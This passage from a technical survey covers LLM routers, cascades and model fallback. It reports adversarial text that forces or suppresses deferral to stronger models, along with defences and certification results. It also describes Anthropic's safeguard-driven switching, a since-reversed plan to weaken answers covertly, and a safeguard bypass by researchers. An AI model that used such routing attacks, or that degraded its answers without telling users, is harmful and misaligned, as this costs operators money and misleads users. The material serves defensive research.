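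Routers have a similar weakness. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) tested commercial routers by adding short pieces of text to queries. They took the text from attacks on open-source routers because they could not see inside the commercial ones.

- With Unify, 79–91% of the queries that would have gone to the cheaper model went to the expensive one, and the total cost rose by a factor of 1.7.
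- With OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 added texts sent every query to the most expensive model it used, which raised the cost more than eightfold. The rest had no effect.
- With NotDiamond, only 15–21% of the cheaper model's queries moved. It already sent 82% of ordinary queries to the expensive model, so an attacker had less to gain.

These tests date from around November 2024, and the products have probably changed since. The large models mostly ignored the added text and answered the question. Shafran and colleagues suggest that training makes language models tolerant of noisy input, while the routers in front of them lack that tolerance.

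*When Efficiency Backfires* (May 2026) tested attacks on language model cascades in 33 configurations built from 12 model architectures, using nine datasets and four kinds of task. The largest increases across the tests were 148.9% in token cost and 108.9% in running time.

### Suppressing deferral

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked the same four open-source routers in both directions. The strong model was GPT-4o and the weak one was Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model. On 100 school mathematics problems, the strong model scored 58% alone and the weak one 14%. The researchers set each router to send half the problems to each model. The table shows attacks by someone who could see the router's scores but not its internal workings.

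| Router | Moved from weak to strong | Change in score | Moved from strong to weak | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | 98.6% | 34.0 → 57.6 | 74.2% | 34.0 → 18.1 |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 38.0 → 57.6 | 94.8% | 38.0 → 15.1 |
| Comparison with past queries | 89.6% | 38.0 → 56.0 | 71.4% | 38.0 → 21.5 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 85.8% | 33.0 → 54.9 | 10.4% | 33.0 → 33.8 |

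On these problems, the routers did only about as well as chance even without an attack. Choosing a model by coin toss would score about 36%, halfway between the two models' scores of 14% and 58%, and the four routers scored between 33% and 38%. The attacks changed how often each model answered, but there was little skill in the routers' choices for them to remove.

Moving queries to the weak model was harder. On the other two sets of questions, the attack on the language model router backfired, and the weak model's share of queries fell from 50% to 32.5% on one set and to 42.9% on the other. Zhang and colleagues think this is because almost any strange addition makes a query look more complicated.

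The motive is also weaker, since few people want worse answers to their own questions. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts other people's queries and adds text to them. Someone with that much access could often do more damage by changing the question itself. More plausibly, an attacker would write a document or web page that the victim's system reads, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

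Suppressing deferral does limited damage by itself, because accuracy falls only to the level of the small model. In the first invented example, where the small model would have got half of the deferred images right, the cascade's accuracy would fall from 88.4% to 79.4%. *When Efficiency Backfires* reports drops in accuracy of up to 84.6%, which a change in routing alone could not cause. The small model has to give a wrong answer, and the decision module, usually a separate small language model, has to accept it.

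That study therefore attacked the small model and the decision module together. If an attack fools only the small model, the decision module may reject the answer and pass the query to the large model, which can correct it. If the attack also fools the decision module, the query never reaches the large model, so the large model's greater robustness doesn't help.

### Defences and their cost

A defence has to be much cheaper to run than the large model, or it uses up the savings that justify the switch. This rules out asking another large model to inspect every query. Shafran and colleagues tried a cheaper perplexity filter, since the text they added to queries looked like gibberish. Against attacks on one router, the filter caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones. Once the attacker adapted to the filter, it caught none of the altered queries at the same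 threshold.

RerouteGuard, the defence that Zhang and colleagues built, is a small classifier placed in front of the router. It compares each new query with four ordinary queries and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. Each check takes 0.009 seconds, compared with 0.04 to 8 seconds for the four routers. The attacks moved 86–100% of a set of simple queries to the strong model when there was no defence, and none when RerouteGuard was in place. Letting the four routers vote did not help, because the same added text usually worked against most of them.

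This near-perfect result applies to attacks made by the same three methods that supplied the training examples. The researchers held out some of the added texts for testing, but not a whole method. They also tested attackers who adapted to the defence. Those who could see only its output still failed, while those with full access to its internals succeeded 26–32% of the time, compared with 86–99% without the defence. At that rate, an attacker who can easily try again will soon get through.

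False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. RerouteGuard wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary queries on average. If 10 of 10,000 queries were attacks, a rate of 2.5% would block about 250 legitimate queries to stop those 10. In a separate test, it wrongly flagged 4% of complex legitimate queries, the kind that most need the strong model.

The operator could send a suspicious query to the weak model instead of blocking it. An attacker trying to force deferral then gains nothing, and an honest user still gets an answer. But an attacker who wants to suppress deferral can then do so easily, by adding any text that sets off the filter. The right response to a suspicious query therefore depends on which attack the operator fears more.

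Shafran and colleagues also suggest giving each user a separate threshold, adjusted so that roughly the same share of each user's queries goes to the strong model. This limits how much any one user can use the strong model, whatever the queries contain. However, it is unfair to users whose questions really are hard, and it works poorly for new users because the system knows little about them. An attacker can exploit this lack of history by opening many accounts.

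A simpler protection is to limit how much a query's text affects routing. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) advises against feeding untrusted user text directly to a router that can relax its own rules. A hospital could, for example, send every query from its prescribing software to the large model, however easy the query looks. An attacker could then not prevent deferral by changing the wording of these queries, but the hospital would give up the savings on easy ones.

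The same paper describes a slower problem in routers that learn from their own past decisions. If a router keeps sending one type of query to a model that handles it badly, later training includes few examples of another model handling it well, so the router learns to repeat the mistake. An attacker who can submit many queries and see where they go could create this bias deliberately. Sending a small random share of queries to other models, as suggested earlier for monitoring, would provide some of the missing examples.

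### Local robustness

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better one. A certificate can, within limits. A classifier F is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

This means no change of size ε or less alters the label. Size can be measured as the largest change to any single pixel or as a total over all pixels. A certified label can still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose label is both correct and certified.

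A certifier is a procedure that checks this condition for one input and returns yes or no. It is sound if it returns yes only when the classifier is locally robust at that input. A "no" can mean either that the label is fragile or that the certifier failed to find a proof.

### Why a cascade of certified models need not be certified

A cascade seems a natural way to combine such classifiers. The system runs the first model and its certifier, accepts the label if the certifier returns yes, and otherwise tries the next model. If no model has a certificate, the system uses the last model's label without one. The system treats the cascade's output as certified whenever one of the models has a certificate.

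Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that this claim can be false even if every certifier is sound. Their proof needs only two models, A and B, and two inputs:

1. At x, A has no certificate. The cascade goes on to B, which has a certificate for "cat", so the cascade returns "cat" and claims that it is certified.
2. At x′, which is within ε of x, A has a certificate for "dog". This is possible because A's certificate at x′ only requires A to answer "dog" at every point within ε of x′. One of those points is x, where A was free to answer "dog" because the cascade ignored its answer.
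3. At x′, the cascade therefore stops at A and returns "dog".

The label changed within ε of x, so the cascade's certificate at x was false. Neither model broke its own guarantee.

As a toy example, suppose the input is a single number and ε is 1. Model A labels every number below 5 "dog" and all others "cat", so it has a certificate only for numbers more than 1 away from 5. Model B labels everything "cat", so it has a certificate for every number.

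| Input | Model A | Model B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | dog, no certificate | cat, certificate | cat, claims a certificate |
| 3.8 | dog, certificate | cat, certificate | dog, claims a certificate |

The two inputs are only 0.7 apart, so both of the cascade's certificates are false. A small change can cause an earlier model to answer instead, as in the proof, or make the first model lose its certificate, so that the input passes to a later model. The certificates cover each model's label but not the choice of model.

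Mangal and colleagues then attacked cascades that other researchers had published in 2018, whose models had sound certifiers. The table shows four of the 15 cascades. "Largest change" is the most each pixel may change, as a share of its full range.

| Images | Largest change | Best single model, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
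| Handwritten digits | 10% | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 30% | 58.0% | 65.5% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |

The first row is the paper's main example, which its abstract rounds to 11% accuracy against a claimed 97% for the cascade. The single model in that row had a valid guarantee for 95.5% of the images, so adding more models raised the claimed figure by less than a percentage point and removed nearly all the actual robustness.

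The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Mangal and colleagues write that cascades under attack almost always did worse than the best single model's certified accuracy, but their results show this for only 7 of the 15 cascades, and all 7 were tested on handwritten digits. Part of the difference may be that the attacker was allowed to make larger changes to the digits, which gave more room to find a point where another model takes over. The CIFAR-10 cascades still have no valid certificate. Their accuracy was measured under only one attack, and a better attack could lower it.

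### Voting with certificates

Mangal and colleagues also proposed a sound way to combine the models. Every model votes, possibly with different weights, and the label with the most votes wins. The combined answer gets a certificate only if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival

Models with certificates keep the same label under any input change of size up to ε. In the worst case, all the uncertified votes go to the strongest rival label. If the winner's certified votes still outnumber the rival's total, no change within ε can alter the result.

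Suppose five models have equal votes. Three have a certificate for "cat", one has a certificate for "dog", and one answers "dog" without a certificate. The combined answer is "cat" with a certificate, because the three certified "cat" votes outnumber the other two votes. If one of the "cat" models loses its certificate, "cat" still wins by three votes to two. But that vote could now move to "dog", so the combined answer has no certificate.

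Voting can increase certified accuracy in principle. Suppose each of three models is right and certified on 50 of 100 images, and exactly two of them are right and certified on each of the first 75. Two certified votes always outnumber the third, so the majority vote is certified on those 75 images.

Weighted voting never beat the best single model in Mangal and colleagues' tests. In the published cascades, each later model had been trained only on images that the earlier ones could not certify, so the models rarely certified the same images. The procedure for learning the weights usually gave more than 99% of the vote to one model. When the researchers trained three models separately on the full data, the models were too similar for voting to help. Voting also requires running every model on every input, which removes the compute savings that most cascades are built for.

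### Choosing between a certified network and an accurate one

A system can also keep the switch and certify it. In a compositional architecture, a selector S sends each input either to a network with certificates or to a more accurate network without them:

F(x) = S(x) × F_certified(x) + (1 − S(x)) × F_accurate(x)

The selector S(x) is either 1 or 0, so the system uses only one network's answer. Suppose the certified network labels a picture "stop sign" and no small change to the picture can alter that label. The system can still be fooled if a small change flips the selector, because the accurate network then answers and may give any label. The selector therefore needs its own certificate, and the guarantee for the whole system covers only changes small enough to fall within both certificates.

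Researchers proposed this design in 2021 with certifiers that worked well only for small networks. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extended it to large ones through randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p_A under the noise, and every other label has at most p_B, the result can't change within a distance of

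R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.5, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.64, while 99% and 1% give 1.16. The system estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence instead of complete certainty.

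Horváth and colleagues mainly used the entropy of the certified network's output as the selector. The certified network handles images that give low entropy, and the accurate network handles the rest, much as in a confidence-based cascade, but they smooth and certify this decision too. If neither choice can be certified, the system returns a label only when the two networks agree, and otherwise abstains. The accurate network can be much larger without adding much computation, because it runs once per image while the certified network processes many noisy copies.

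The next table shows results on ImageNet at four entropy thresholds. The first and last rows are the accurate and the certified network alone.

| Threshold | Images sent to certified network | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy, radius 0.25 | Certified accuracy, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 33.6% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 48.4% | 39.2% |
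| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 51.6% | 42.2% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the system loses 3.4 points of accuracy on clean images and gains a guarantee at radius 1.0 for 28.2% of them, two thirds of what the certified network achieves alone. An operator can change the threshold later without retraining either network.

The paper's main result is that its combined system was 15.8 percentage points more accurate on clean images than a single smoothed network with the same average certified radius. However, two systems with the same average radius can protect different numbers of images. The combined system's certified network used twice as much noise as the single network, which tends to give larger radii to fewer images, so the combined system probably left more images with no guarantee.

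The table shows the same limitation. At a threshold of 0.1, the system labels 80.0% of clean images correctly but has a guarantee at radius 0.25 for only 33.6%. An attacker who can choose the image will choose one without a guarantee, where the accurate network is as vulnerable as any ordinary one. An operator may reasonably accept partial coverage for random errors, but against a deliberate attacker the certificate is much more useful if users can see which answers have one.

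These certificates also cover only small changes. A change of 1.0 in Euclidean distance, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values of a standard ImageNet input, alters each value by about 0.26% of its range. The frame that Liu and colleagues added is a far larger change because it replaces whole strips of the picture. The attacks on routers add words, so pixel distances don't apply to them.

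### Training the deferral rule to resist attack

Work since 2025 has also produced guarantees for systems that learn when to defer, but these are guarantees about training, not certificates for individual inputs. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that first train a model and several experts, then train a separate rule to choose among them. It considers attacks that cause any wrong choice and attacks that steer inputs to one particular expert. The second kind could be profitable if, for example, a medical system pays a specialist for each case and an associate of that specialist alters the inputs to send more cases there.

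Their training method, SARD, makes the choice harder to change. The rule gives every expert a score and picks the highest. For each expert, the training loss has the form

ordinary loss + ν × (largest change in the score differences within distance γ)

The second term penalises a rule whose preferences shift when the input changes slightly. The parameter ν sets the weight of this penalty, and γ is the size of attack the designer wants to resist.

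The researchers compared SARD with standard training on CIFAR-100, using three simulated experts. The third was deliberately weak and could identify only a few of the classes.

| Test | Standard training | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that causes any wrong choice | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that steers images to the first expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Attack that steers images to the second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
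| Attack that steers images to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD helps a lot under attack but lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.8 points. Against the attack that causes any wrong choice, it would raise overall accuracy only if attackers altered more than about 15% of the inputs. The loss on clean data was much smaller in two other tests. When the system had to locate objects in photographs, SARD scored 43.9 on clean images, compared with 44.4 for standard training, and 39.0 under attack, compared with 9.7. When it predicted house prices, SARD had the same error as standard training on clean data, and its error barely changed under attack.

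The theoretical guarantee connects the loss used in training to the loss that matters, which is the cost of bad choices under the worst permitted attack. Under certain assumptions about the rule, Montreuil and colleagues prove that

excess loss under attack ≤ ε₀ + c × ε₁

Here ε₀ is how far the main model is from the best it could be, ε₁ is how far the rule's training loss is from its minimum, and c is a constant (about 0.69 for the usual cross-entropy loss). Good training therefore brings the rule close to the best possible performance under attack. That best performance may still be poor, and the bound doesn't identify which inputs are safe.

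Both the theory and the tests assume that the attack changes which expert is chosen but not what each expert answers. The real losses could therefore be larger, as they could for the crop-damage cascade that Hagbe and colleagues tested.

The assumption is especially unrealistic when one network both classifies the input and decides whether to defer, as in Mozannar and Sontag's method, because a single change can then alter both the label and the decision. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to this case in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, for both classification and numerical prediction. They again supply training losses designed to resist attack, with theoretical guarantees.

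## Model switching in Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI can switch models based on the content of a conversation. Anthropic's Claude Fable models are the most capable it offers to the general public, but flagged requests about biology, cybersecurity and some AI development go to a less capable Claude Opus model instead. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would move ChatGPT conversations showing acute distress to a slower but more capable reasoning model.

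### Why Fable falls back to a weaker model

In an ordinary fallback, the simpler model takes over because a disturbance affects it less, and its lower performance is an unwanted side effect. A request that Anthropic's safeguards flag may be perfectly clear, and Fable 5 could probably answer it better than Opus 5, but Anthropic switches to Opus because its lower capability limits the harm it can do. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says Anthropic uses Opus 5 because it lacks Fable 5's biological capability and so can't help a malicious user as much.

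Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved users. In the launch announcement, Anthropic argued that falling back to an answer from Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model, was far better for users than a refusal. The fallback also let Anthropic release Fable 5 earlier, because more precise safeguards would have taken weeks or months longer.

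The fallback model now depends on the subject. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, but flagged cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 on higher-risk cybersecurity requests, so sending them to Opus 5 first would often just add a step.

The switch can prevent only harm that Fable could do and Opus couldn't. That difference is large for developing software exploits. Anthropic reports in the launch system card, a document of safety tests, that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 with its safeguards performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

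In one disputed case the difference was much smaller. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model from June 12 until July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases and sends the requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic justifies this as a safety margin, since blocking some requests that are probably harmless makes it less likely that a harmful one gets through.

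### One request from start to finish

Suppose a chemist using the Claude app asks Fable 5.2 to help design a molecule for a new drug. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check the request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Text the chemist didn't write can therefore trigger a switch to another model.

This screening can itself be a cascade. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a low-compute probe checks Opus 5's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model for judgement.

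Anthropic treats much of molecular design as dual-use, meaning the same work could help or harm people, so the classifiers will probably flag the chemist's request. The app then reruns it on Opus 5, shows a notice about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If Opus's own safeguards also block the request, the chemist gets no answer.

The conversation stays on Opus 5 until the chemist selects Fable again. This avoids the flapping seen in Bing's overload controller, but the chemist's later questions go to the weaker model even if they are harmless. Returning to Fable may cause another switch if the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they choose what to do next.

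The table shows the current rules, from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| Flagged request | Model that answers | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Some frontier AI development | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | None | Yes |

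At launch, Anthropic also sent requests to Opus 4.8 when it suspected distillation, in which a rival trains a model on Claude's outputs. Attempts to extract Fable's reasoning now get no answer from any model.

Software that uses Fable through Anthropic's API doesn't switch models by default. As Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, a blocked request returns a response marked as a refusal, usually with the category that triggered it. The response has HTTP's standard success code, so a developer who monitors only error codes will miss the refusal. Developers can opt in to a fallback, either by accepting Anthropic's recommended model for each category or by listing up to three models to try in order. The response then names the model that answered.

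For about an hour after such a fallback, the API normally sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model, so the customer doesn't pay for attempts that the classifiers would probably block again.

The API's fallback doesn't protect against outages. If Fable is overloaded or fails, the API returns an error without trying another model. If the classifiers block a request while the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the refusal. Anyone who needs a service to survive an outage has to build a separate fallback, as Trustly did for its fraud model.

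The customer may have to pay for both attempts. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) says that at launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests blocked before any output. Anthropic now charges for them in the three categories marked in the table, where it measured few false positives, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked biology request of 50,000 tokens would cost 50 cents, and the answer from Opus would cost extra. If the classifiers stop an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the part already written, whatever the category.

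Switching models also loses the savings from caching. Anthropic can cache a long conversation so that a model doesn't have to process it again at full price, but each model needs its own cache. At launch, writing to the cache cost at least 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading from it cost a tenth of that price. Moving a conversation with 50,000 cached tokens to Opus would therefore cost at least as much as 62,500 ordinary input tokens, while reading it from an existing cache would cost as much as 5,000. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that removes this difference.

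### Harmless requests that fall back

Anthropic estimated at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests the classifiers correctly flagged, so it isn't a false positive rate. The rate also differed greatly between users. Someone building an online shop might never see a fallback, while a biologist would have seen one for almost every biology question. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" caused a downgrade when a journalist tried it, though Fable answered the same question normally soon afterwards.

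*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests that found the same concentration in science. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, tested Fable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 must therefore have answered 37.6% of all the questions correctly in Fable's place. This supports Anthropic's view that a fallback is much better than a refusal, at least on questions that the weaker model can answer.

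Switching models may lower performance more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests extended work with software tools, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

When Anthropic added the new cybersecurity classifier at the end of June, it warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compared the two releases on the company's own tests.

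| Test | Original release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from system records | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Software integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Professional-services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier. Nearly all the loss was in debugging, where Anthropic had predicted more false positives, which fits that explanation. But Mercor doesn't separate the tasks that Opus 4.8 answered from those that Fable answered, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 19-point drop came from switching. Across the two software tests, the re-released Fable still averaged 54.8%, compared with 45.3% for Opus 4.8.

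Biology is difficult to filter because dangerous and beneficial work can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Attackers can also disguise their requests, and classifiers can be attacked much as routers can. Anthropic therefore began by blocking almost all biology questions.

In August 2026, it rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should flag and retrained the classifier on them. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Everyday health questions and clinical work benefited most. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still fall back, so Fable is unsuitable for professional biology research without special access.

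The 85% figure measures the reduction in fallbacks, not in errors, so a classifier that never flagged anything would achieve 100%. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but did not report in the announcement how often it missed such requests. Anthropic reports fewer false positives for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, although Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

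### The dispute over hidden weakening

According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), Fable at launch would not switch to another model for requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialised chips. It would still answer, but less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or giving it a little extra training. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage Zvi reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

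Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that enforcing this technically would avoid helping the companies most willing to break those terms. This reasoning supports the restriction more directly than it supports keeping the restriction secret, though secrecy could help because a rival would also learn from a notice that a classifier had caught its request.

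The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Other critics worried that academics would no longer be able to test the model properly or use it for research in the public interest. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to improve some training code and gets a poor suggestion. Without a notice that a weaker model answered, she may conclude that her idea doesn't work instead of discounting the result or asking elsewhere.

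The estimate of 0.03% understates the harm of hidden weakening because users can't tell whether they are affected. Anyone doing related work has reason to suspect that a bad answer was weakened, even when it is an ordinary mistake.

Some objections had little to do with secrecy and would apply to a visible restriction too. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier AI research while undermining others who tried to do the same. He warned that this would increase the imbalance of power (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

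Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Its spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that this was partly to protect the US lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

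The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. A plausible reason is that visible switches reveal roughly where the boundary lies, so Anthropic needs a wider margin around it. But by September, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. If that measurement is right, making the switches visible added few false positives in the long run.

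A recorded switch can still be easy to overlook. When testers ran Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, each switch was recorded in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. They had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

### ChatGPT and signs of distress

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The router already chose between quick chat models and reasoning models. OpenAI's reason for the change was that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate, although the evidence from other models on longer reasoning is mixed.

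Users noticed the switching later that month. According to The Decoder, one user found in a technical review that ChatGPT often moved harmless emotional or personal messages, and questions about its own persona, to a stricter model. Critics called the system patronising and complained that users were not told when or why a switch had happened.

In a reply reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the router was a test that worked one message at a time and switched away from the default model only temporarily. He said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This disclosure is weaker than Anthropic's notice because users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask. But a mistaken switch in ChatGPT affects one message, while in the Claude app it lasts until the user changes the model back.

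The complaints also show that users can see a switch to a more careful model as a downgrade. Many complaints concerned GPT-4o, an older model to which some users had become emotionally attached. For these users, a reasoning model's reply might lack the tone they had chosen GPT-4o for, even if it handled distress better.

In October 2025, OpenAI changed where ChatGPT sent sensitive parts of a conversation, to give users a helpful response sooner. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), these would now go to GPT-5 Instant, a quick chat model, if the user had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model. On October 3, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. There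 was less reason to make someone in a crisis wait for a slower model once a quick one could respond well to distress.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models for these conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes other measures but doesn't mention routing to a reasoning model. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to recognise danger that builds up over a conversation and had added safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes about serious warning signs in earlier conversations. In tests of difficult cases, these changes improved the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

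## Designing the whole: models, thresholds, capacity and tests

Anthropic accepts some unnecessary fallbacks because it considers a harmful answer much worse than a weaker one. Engineers can make this kind of judgement for any switching system by putting a price on each outcome:

1. List the disturbances the system is likely to meet and estimate how often each one occurs.
2. Measure every candidate model under each disturbance, including the backups.
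3. Put a price on wrong answers, delay, extra compute and lost detail.
4. For each disturbance, choose the response with the lowest expected loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a recycling plant uses a camera and a small image model to identify the type of plastic in each item on a conveyor belt, and dust slowly covers the lens. The plant can respond in five ways (all the numbers are invented).

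| Response | What happens to the item | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The plant uses the small model's answer | None |
| Defer | A larger model examines the same picture | 1 cent for compute and delay |
| Fall back | A simple model uses an infrared sensor instead of the camera | 0.2 cents |
| Answer coarsely | The item goes into a bale of mixed plastic, which sells for less | 2.5 cents |
| Abstain | A worker sorts the item by hand | 6 cents |

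A mistake contaminates a bale and costs 20 cents. The engineers measure how often each response leads to a mistake:

| Response | Clean lens | Light dust | Heavy dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4% | 20% | 60% |
| Defer | 2% | 8% | 45% |
| Fall back | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Answer coarsely | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| Abstain | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The expected loss per item is the error rate times 20 cents, plus the extra cost. For example, the expected loss from deferring under light dust is 0.08 × 20 + 1 = 2.6 cents.

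| Response | Clean lens | Light dust | Heavy dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | **0.8** | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Defer | 1.4 | **2.6** | 10.0 |
| Fall back | 3.2 | 3.2 | **3.2** |
| Answer coarsely | 2.7 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Abstain | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The plant should keep the small model's answer when the lens is clean, defer to the larger model under light dust and fall back to the infrared model under heavy dust. The infrared model is the least accurate of the three on a clean lens, but dust on the camera doesn't affect it.

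The other two responses are useful when something else is also wrong. If the infrared sensor breaks under heavy dust, the worker is the best option. If it breaks under light dust while the larger model is overloaded, the coarse answer is best. It costs 3.3 cents, compared with 4.0 cents for keeping the small model's answer.

The prices matter as much as the error rates. If a mistake costs a dollar, perhaps because the plant is looking for batteries that could start a fire, the plant should defer even when the lens is clean and use the worker whenever there is any dust on it.

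How often a disturbance occurs helps show which responses are worth building, though it doesn't change which response is best when the disturbance happens. Suppose the lens is clean 90% of the time, lightly dusty 8% and heavily dusty 2%. Choosing the best response each time costs an average of 0.99 cents per item, compared with 1.28 cents for always keeping the small model's answer. Without the infrared sensor, the average would rise by 0.056 cents, or $560 a day for a plant that sorts a million items a day, so the sensor is worth having if it costs less than that. If the lens were always clean, the average would fall to 0.8 cents without any switching, so the plant should also find out what it costs to wipe the lens more often.

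### Setting the thresholds

The table treats all items at a given dust level the same way. A cascade can do better by keeping the small model's confident answers. The ideal deferral rule is to keep an answer if its expected loss, 20 × (1 − p₁), is lower than that of the best alternative. This gives a confidence threshold of 93% for a clean lens, 87% for light dust and 84% for heavy dust.

The threshold falls as the lens gets dirtier because the alternatives get worse too, so a moderately confident answer is more often worth keeping. These thresholds are based on the assumptions that the small model's confidence is calibrated and that the alternatives are as accurate on hard items as on average. Dust would probably make the small model's confidence miscalibrated, so the engineers need to correct it using dusty pictures or set higher thresholds.

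The system also has to estimate how dusty the lens is. If it mistakes heavy dust for light dust, it defers when it should fall back and loses an extra 6.8 cents per item. The opposite mistake costs only 0.6 cents. The plant should therefore defer only if it is at least 92% sure that the dust is light. A gap between the thresholds for switching and switching back, as in the verified controllers, would keep the system from alternating rapidly between deferring and falling back when the estimate is close to the boundary.

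### Errors that two models share

The gain from deferral also depends on how often the two models fail on the same inputs.

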